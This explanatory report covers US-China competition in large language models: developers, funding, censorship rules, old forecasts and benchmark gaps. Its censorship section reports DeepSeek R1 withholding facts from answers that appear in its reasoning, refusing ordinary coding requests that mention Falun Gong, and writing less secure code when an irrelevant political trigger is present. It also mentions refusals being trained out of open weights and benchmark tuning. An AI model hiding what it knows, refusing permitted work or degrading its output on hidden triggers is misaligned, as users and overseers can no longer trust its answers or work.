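# The US-China competition in large language models and how to reason about it

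## Who is competing, and at what?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The technology reached the general public in November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM. A month earlier, the US government had begun to restrict China's access to the chips used to train LLMs. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes the two events as a double shock for Chinese developers and recalls that commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there.

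Four years on, American companies still have the most capable models. Chinese companies are some months behind and give many of their models away. People in both countries call this a race, but they do not all mean the same contest.

### How developers make a language model

An LLM is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. These numbers start out random, so the output is random at first.

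Pre-training gives a model's weights useful values. The developer gathers trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, and a program works through them. At each point it compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns a good deal of grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because they help with prediction. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

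Further training turns the LLM into a product. In one common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to adjust the LLM's weights. A newer method uses tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that has to pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

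All of it takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, the training would take one H100 about 475 years, or 10,000 of them working together about two and a half weeks.

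Experiments, further training and answering users' questions all add to the cost. Many developers reduce it with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Meinhardt and colleagues report that R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Besides the machines for training models and serving users, costs include data and talent, according to Liu Gang, an economist quoted in the state-run Global Times article *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance*.

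### Open and closed weights

The valuable product of training is the file of weights, since anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which makes the model closed, or publish it for others to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Meinhardt and colleagues treat openness as a gradient, with many kinds of licence along it, and point out that developers seldom publish the training data and code as well. Few open-weight models are therefore, strictly speaking, "open source".

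Outsiders who have the weights can keep their data on their own machines and retrain the model for a new purpose. They can also train away the refusals that the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the file. But not everyone has the hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s, so the people who run it at full size are mostly companies, universities, or customers of a cloud service that hosts it.

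Leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights and leading American ones mostly do not, with exceptions on both sides. Many early Chinese models were adaptations of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in 2025. The Chinese search company Baidu argued for closed models until June 2025, when it published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Publishing a model's weights improves its developer's standing among researchers and attracts users who may later pay for something else. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether this will bring in enough money. They also find that the Chinese government has encouraged open models mainly by creating favourable conditions, with little direct subsidy to developers.

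### The developers

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, Meta made Llama and now makes Muse, and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on investors and have raised far more than any Chinese start-up. In 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $65 billion in another, according to Outlook Business in *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

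DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funded it until 2026. It then raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside round. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion of that and kept control, while a government-backed AI fund put in only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A second round valued the company at about $92 billion. Investors in that round included the internet group Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned operator China Mobile, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

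Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, also relies on investors' money. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, founded it in 2023. Alibaba and Tencent own stakes, and the state fund that invested in DeepSeek helped lead a $3.5 billion round in July 2026, according to Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026). A later round valued the company at around $50 billion, wallstreet-online reported in *50 Milliarden*.

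Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. It came out of Tsinghua University with money from Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies, and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It then raised about $4 billion in July and another $5 billion in September, partly through convertible bonds in the September round, as Business Standard reported in *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales*.

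The other three are established internet companies that can pay for models out of older businesses. Alibaba, a publicly traded e-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider, uses its Qwen models to attract cloud customers. ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models. It earned $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year before because of its AI spending, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its co-founder Zhang Yiming has told staff that the company will invest up to $70 billion over three years. But he does not expect ByteDance to match the top American labs before 2029 or 2030, and says those labs pre-train on datasets orders of magnitude larger than ByteDance's, as City News Service reported in *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*.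 Baidu, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, funds its Ernie models from search advertising and, increasingly, cloud services. For the third quarter of 2026, Baidu (2026) reported weak online advertising but 8.2 billion yuan of revenue from AI cloud infrastructure, 94% more than a year before.

The two governments set rules and supply some of the money, but the competitors are mostly companies, and much of their competition is domestic. Days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, Alibaba, a Moonshot shareholder, responded with a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai while building its own models. American companies overtake one another just as quickly, so they would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, a drop ABC News attributed to new releases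 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### A short timeline

- **October 2022:** The US government imposes export controls on the most powerful AI chips and on chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** Baidu presents Ernie Bot, an early Chinese answer to ChatGPT.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffers the largest one-day loss of market value in US history.
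- **July 2026:** Moonshot presents Kimi K3 and publishes its weights.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the public models on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the Chinese ones with 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The leaders are different on Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd. In Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth, as ITHome reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

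### Four meanings of "the AI race"

Tests of this kind have shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is partly because the debate mixes the capability of the best models with other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which have little bearing on it. "The AI race" can mean at least four contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

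Most rankings are about who has the *most capable model*. Here the competitors are the developers of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. This competition has no defined end, and a lead may last only until a rival's next release.

A contest for the *widest use* is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, government and daily life. A weaker model can win it if it is cheap and easy to adapt. Meinhardt and colleagues say DeepSeek's R1 was appealing because it was free to modify, inexpensive to run and good enough for many purposes. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of LLMs on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while the best closed American models still scored slightly higher than any Chinese model. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, because they leave out closed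 models and nobody has a full record of what people do with an open model after downloading it.

*Military advantage* is a contest between states, and part of it concerns cyberattack. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as systems that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, ABC News reported. But armed forces gain from a model only after they have tested it, secured it and built it into their work. The country with the second-best model might do that sooner. Much of this work is secret, so outsiders have no ranking to consult.

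The last meaning is *first arrival at artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some American and Chinese companies say openly that they are aiming for it. Liang, for example, has promised DeepSeek's investors to keep pursuing AGI, according to Mint. Unlike the other contests, this one may have a finish line. Some people expect one because they think AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, so the first to reach AGI could gain a permanent lead. Others doubt that progress would accelerate that much, or that rivals would stay behind for long.

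How much a lead of a few months matters depends heavily on the contest. A company that releases a product six months late loses customers but can win some of them back. If AGI works as believers in a finish line expect, a six-month lead could decide the contest permanently, and the argument for haste rests mostly on this possibility.

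## What did analysts conclude about China after ChatGPT, and were they right?

In the spring of 2023, several Western analysts judged that China would struggle to match American language models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a large improvement on the first ChatGPT, while Baidu had launched Ernie Bot with a prerecorded demonstration. These judgements mattered in Washington, where politicians and executives were arguing over whether the United States could regulate its AI companies without losing its lead. Some of the judgements held up well, but others were out of date within two years.

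### The forecasts

In April 2023, Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, described three obstacles for Chinese developers in The China Project's *ChatGPT and China*, and expected each to matter most at a different time. In the short term it would be "political alignment", or making a model's answers acceptable to the Communist Party, which would leave engineers less time for other work, such as teaching models to use software tools. In the medium term it would be chips. US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, out of China. Triolo thought the slower versions Nvidia made for Chinese customers would be good enough at first, but that the disadvantage would grow as Western companies moved to newer hardware. In the long term, he expected the two countries' rules, hardware and software to grow apart, and generative AI to split faster than most technologies.

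Triolo did not conclude that China would lose. More than 20 Chinese firms already had ambitions in the field, and the controls gave them a reason to get more out of weaker chips and to design their own. He warned that Washington might have ensured that Chinese companies would dominate generative AI at home and in developing countries that favour Beijing's approach.

In *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*, the economist argued that censorship was a much deeper handicap. He reasoned that language models learn from text, and the Party removes whole subjects from the Chinese internet, including the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and human rights in Tibet and Xinjiang. Chinese models would therefore learn from a narrower and more distorted record. Roach admitted that nobody could measure the effect precisely. As a rough guide, he used a survey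 by the campaign group Freedom House, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content, against an average of 20. He predicted that China would end up with "small language models".

American politicians and executives were more worried about China. After thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Senator Mike Rounds told a hearing that it would be riskier to pause while rivals leapt ahead. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned another hearing that regulation could slow American industry enough for China or someone else to make faster progress, although he also asked Congress to regulate.

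The Diplomat's *China Isn’t Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* quotes Rounds and then argues that China was not in a race over language models. Chinese researchers had concentrated on other fields, such as computer vision and industrial applications. China's leaders had more to fear than American ones from chatbots that make things up, because a made-up answer might be political. China's manufacturing-based economy also had less to gain from automating office work. As further evidence, the article cites Chinese developers publishing fewer new language models in 2022, and Beijing floating a large subsidy package for chipmakers but backing away from it a month later.

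Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered the worried camp in June 2023 with a Foreign Affairs article, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked, summarised the article as arguing that fears of regulation handing China the lead were overblown. Chinese researchers had told the three writers that China's models were at least two or three years behind. The three also warned that impressive numbers could mislead. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but only because it combined several models.

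The three also stressed China's dependence on foreign chips and research. They found 17 Chinese language models that ran on Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese chips. Much Chinese work reproduced or adapted foreign research, so Chinese progress would probably slow if American progress did. Censorship was another obstacle. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The three argued that because China was so far behind and its companies already faced stricter rules, Washington could regulate from a position of strength.

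### From the April draft to registration

Much of the pessimism about regulation rested on draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed on 11 April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated them into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft covered research and development as well as public services. Generated content had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate". Companies had to be able to ensure that their training data were truthful, which is close to impossible with trillions of tokens from the web. If a model produced forbidden content, its provider had three months to train it not to do so again. Providers that refused to correct violations risked suspension and fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

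The final version came out in July, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls an unusually quick turnaround. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English text of the rules that took effect on 15 August, shows how much the CAC had given up. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China is exempt. Providers no longer have to ensure that training data are true, but they must take effective measures to make the data more truthful. The final rules also drop the three-month deadline and the schedule of fines. The law firm Cooley (2023) noted that the CAC had also removed a duty to check users' real identities and a restriction on profiling them.

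The core political requirements remained. Services must uphold socialist values and must not produce content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*, which draws on months of conversations with Chinese companies, attributes the lighter text to their extensive feedback and reports that regulation was not slowing development. Regulation did slow the first launches, though, and Ernie Bot, which Baidu had presented in March, reached the general public only at the end of August, in a first batch of eight approved models. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy regulation for this late start,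 but adds that the list later grew to 117 models, many of them competitive on global leaderboards. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, also describes the test a model must pass. The provider submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by answering within official limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse everything. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The regulator continued to intervene after launch, and in a 2025 campaign it had companies tighten their filters for political content.

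### What censorship costs a model

In his April article, Triolo explained how a developer can satisfy these rules even if its model has learned the forbidden facts. The developer first pre-trains the model on uncensored text, as an American company would. Human raters then compare the model's answers on forbidden topics and mark a refusal or the official line as better than a frank reply. American companies use the same technique to stop models from producing hateful text. The model may still have the facts in its weights, but it becomes much less likely to state them. Triolo thought pre-training only on censored text was risky, because users would bring up forbidden subjects anyway and a model with no training on them might respond unpredictably.

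Companies usually add a keyword filter. According to Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, the user has to restart the conversation if a sensitive word appears in their question or the model's reply. The filter is separate software on the company's servers, so someone who downloads the weights avoids it but still gets the effects of the political training.

Tests of DeepSeek's R1 suggest that the model often still has the knowledge it withholds. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), gave R1 prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Facts that appeared in the reasoning were missing or reworded in the answers. The security company CrowdStrike reported something similar in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), after running the downloaded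 weights without any outside filter. When a request mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 often planned the code in detail and then declined to write it. It refused 45% of such requests.

Another clue comes from V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on about 10,000 prompts selected because R1 censored its answers to them. V3 censored only about 13%. Choosing the prompts by R1's behaviour exaggerates the difference, but the two models share their pre-training, so much of R1's extra censorship probably came from what DeepSeek did after pre-training.

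The damage is large on political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time (about 36% for DeepSeek's), while none of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, up to 22% compared with at most 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

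Weaker technology could explain such results, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, where the difference between the countries was much smaller. They also asked the questions in English, which lowered refusals somewhat but left most of the gap, so the language of the training text cannot be the main cause either. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one from before the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals.

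The effects also reach subjects that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models from 2026 the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive topics, statements about China or its official positions displaced much of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did this in 83% of its Mandarin replies, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in about 14%. Answers about food or geography were unaffected unless they concerned Taiwan. These figures are rough because Claude scored the answers, each question ran only once, and CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may have changed the models' settings.

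CrowdStrike found that political references could make R1's code less secure, even when they were irrelevant to the task. R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of cases when a request contained no political reference, and in 27.2% when the instructions added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended this. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which made its work worse whenever those names came up. An AI judge rated the code, and its ratings matched a human's in 91% of the cases checked.

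Tests show little harm to performance on questions that don't trigger censorship. Yu compared four Chinese models with ChatGPT in early 2024 and found the best only slightly behind on such questions. *R1dacted* reports that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o across a wide range of tasks, and CEIAS credits the Chinese models of 2026 with strong results in coding, mathematics and reasoning. Political training could still have slightly reduced their general performance, but nobody has compared these models with versions that skipped it.

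Chinese censorship also affects American models to some extent. One study found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English (covered in Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Any company that trains a model on Chinese text, wherever the company is based, is using material shaped by China's censors and state media.

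### Scoring the forecasts

Chinese developers caught up much faster than the pessimists expected. DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, only 21 months after GPT-4, and matched GPT-4's successor. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reported that by March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS considered it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at months. But the Americans have stayed ahead, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that they still led after DeepSeek released V4.

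| Forecast of 2023 | Reasoning | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: political alignment is the main short-term obstacle | It takes up engineers' time, and regulators may be strict | Partly right: public launches came months late, but developers adapted quickly |
| Triolo: chips become the obstacle in the medium term | Western rivals keep moving to better hardware | Right that chips would hold developers back, though several still came close to the frontier |
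| Triolo: the two countries' AI systems grow apart | Rules, hardware and software are diverging | Right about rules on content; much less so about models, which cross borders as open weights |
| Triolo: US controls may help Chinese firms dominate at home and in developing countries | Scarcity encourages efficiency and home-grown chips | Strong at home and popular abroad; dominance in developing countries and the controls' part in it remain unproved |
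| Toner, Xiao and Ding: China is years behind and not about to surge ahead | Weak models, foreign chips and research, heavy rules | Wrong about years, right that China would not take the lead |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding: US regulation would not hand China the lead | China is far behind, depends on American progress and regulates more | Untested |
| Roach: censorship leaves China with "small language models" | Censored text makes poor training data | Wrong about general ability, right about political questions |
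| The Diplomat: China is not racing over language models | Other research priorities, political risk, an economy based on manufacturing | Wrong about the companies, at least |
| Rounds and Altman: a pause or regulation could let China get ahead | Rivals would keep going | Untested |

Roach's error was mainly factual. He assumed that limits on what Chinese people may read also applied to what Chinese companies may train on. Censorship does reduce the amount of Chinese-language text available, but developers can add foreign text, and R1's reasoning contains facts that the censors would have removed. Censorship also hasn't put off customers abroad (ChinaFile, *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*), because a programmer in Brazil who wants help with a database, for example, rarely has reason to ask about Tiananmen.

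Toner, Xiao and Ding also overestimated the burden of the CAC's rules on developers, because they wrote a month before the agency softened them. Their larger mistake was to treat the size of the gap as a guide to how long it would last. Chinese models in mid-2023 may well have been where American ones had been two or three years earlier, but catching up can take much less time than that, because the follower already knows what works and can learn from published research. The three saw this copying as a weakness, but it was also a reason to expect fast progress.

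The Diplomat's facts were mostly sound, but they concerned the government more than the companies. Firms saw a market despite Beijing's caution about chatbots and its hesitation over chip subsidies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China* surveyed ten Chinese companies in early 2023 and found Baidu, Alibaba, JD and Qihoo 360 already preparing chatbots or similar tools. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* describes DeepSeek as also having an apparent belief in AGI, which would have been hard to infer from government policy.

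Triolo's warning about the controls is harder to judge, because Chinese firms might have done well without them. Their government helped them at home. In February 2023, regulators told Alibaba and Tencent not to offer access to ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, and OpenAI later cut off Chinese developers itself. Chinese models are also popular abroad. Four of the six most used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, but that ranking covers developers who use one service and is weak evidence about developing countries as a whole. The World Economic Forum (2025) published an assessment that the controls significantly widened the compute gap in the short term and also set off a burst of efficient engineering. Both effects are plausible, and the success of Chinese models does not show which was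 larger.

The two forecasts about American policy are untested because the United States never took the six-month pause. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought regulation was safe because China was weak, while Rounds thought China was strong enough to make a pause dangerous. Neither conclusion follows without an estimate of how much American developers would slow down and how much Chinese developers would slow down with them. The gap has since shrunk, which weakens the case for regulating from a comfortable lead but does not prove Rounds right. One reader replied to the forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that people had clearly been wrong to think China was too far behind to matter, but that what China would do if the West paused was still a matter of theory.

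## How far behind are Chinese models?

In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, a widely cited annual report, put China's best language model 2.7% behind America's best. Caixin Global, in *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), took this to mean that the gap had largely closed. Less than three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. In June, Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), contrasted Stanford's finding with an estimate by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the gap was six to nine months.

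These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests and nobody can convert a percentage on one scale into months on another. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of test questions.

### Where the 2.7% comes from

Stanford's figure is based on Arena, which calculates ratings from its users' votes, much as chess federations rate players from game results. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026).

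A model rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. Opus 4.6 is 39 points ahead, so it should win about 56 votes out of 100.

Stanford apparently divided the 39-point gap by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464, which gives 2.66%. This percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the percentage would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. A model that won nine out of ten votes against the Chinese model would lead by only about 380 points, or 26% by Stanford's method.

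Stanford's own series also casts doubt on the idea of a closing gap, since it shows the American lead growing over the 13 months after February 2025. In that month, DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, according to Caixin Global. That was about six points, enough for o1 to win 51% of votes.

Arena is a useful measure of which answers people prefer to the questions they happen to ask. But many of those questions are easy enough that both models in a comparison answer them well, and then the vote depends on style. A model can therefore get much better at hard problems and gain few votes.

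ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a later estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at "around 3 percent", also described as a record low. A percentage gap makes more sense when the scores are shares of correct answers, since zero then means that a model got nothing right. But the gap still depends on which questions are chosen and how hard they are. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics contest, while on a programming test V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

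### CAISI's eight months

CAISI ran V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covering five fields.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
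| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall rating** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

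The overall rating comes from Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Psychologists developed it for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. CAISI gave equal weight to the five fields and to the benchmarks within each field.

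CAISI then scaled the scores so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Its later reports describe 400 points as a tenfold increase, which is nearly the same. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore means its odds are 12 to 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60% of the time. But if V4 Pro succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do less than five percentage points better, so the two models look similar on easy tests.

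To convert the ratings into a time lag, CAISI looked for when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

### Why DeepSeek's own tests showed near parity

DeepSeek's technical report, by contrast, showed V4 Pro performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and V4 Pro did worse on the ones DeepSeek had left out.

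Nearly all of the deficit comes from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on the hacking exercises, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. It trailed by at most seven points on the other six. The mathematics tests barely distinguish strong models any more. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three percentage points.

The tasks in PortBench and in the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used are also private. A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar problems, and the benchmark's own questions may accidentally end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this matters a great deal. It uses 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50% or 55%, and an open-weight model passing the same score.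 Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. For the period since mid-2024, the results were almost the same when only Chinese open models were counted.

Part of that difference may be an artefact of the testing. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty setup can lower a model's scores without the testers noticing. This is less of a worry with CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models.

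American companies tune their models to tests too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. So the results on private tests do not show that Chinese developers cheat. A simpler explanation is that large American companies have more varied data and more business customers, so their models do better on tasks they were not prepared for.

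CAISI's figure has weaknesses of its own:

- **Weighting.** ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine, and the hacking exercises are the only cyber test. With equal weight for each field, these two and PortBench make up half of the nine-benchmark total, and they are the three on which V4 Pro did worst. Another evaluator could defend different weights and get a smaller gap.
- **Secrecy.** Keeping PortBench private protects it from tuning, but also prevents outsiders from checking it.
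- **Missing data.** CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking exercises from a subset of them.
- **Politics.** CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates".

The political worry is reasonable, but an independent measurement gives almost the same gap for V4 Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scored it at 149.2 on its own index, just below GPT-5's 150. The eight-month estimate is less certain for China as a whole. Four days before V4 Pro came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5 Pro, an American model from October 2025. That puts the best Chinese model about six months behind. The error margins of the two Chinese models overlap, so which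 of them is better is uncertain.

CAISI's next estimate of the lag was also smaller, at six months. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the suite by then, so some of the apparent progress since V4 Pro may come from the change of tests. The scores are also sensitive to prompting. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

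### A longer record

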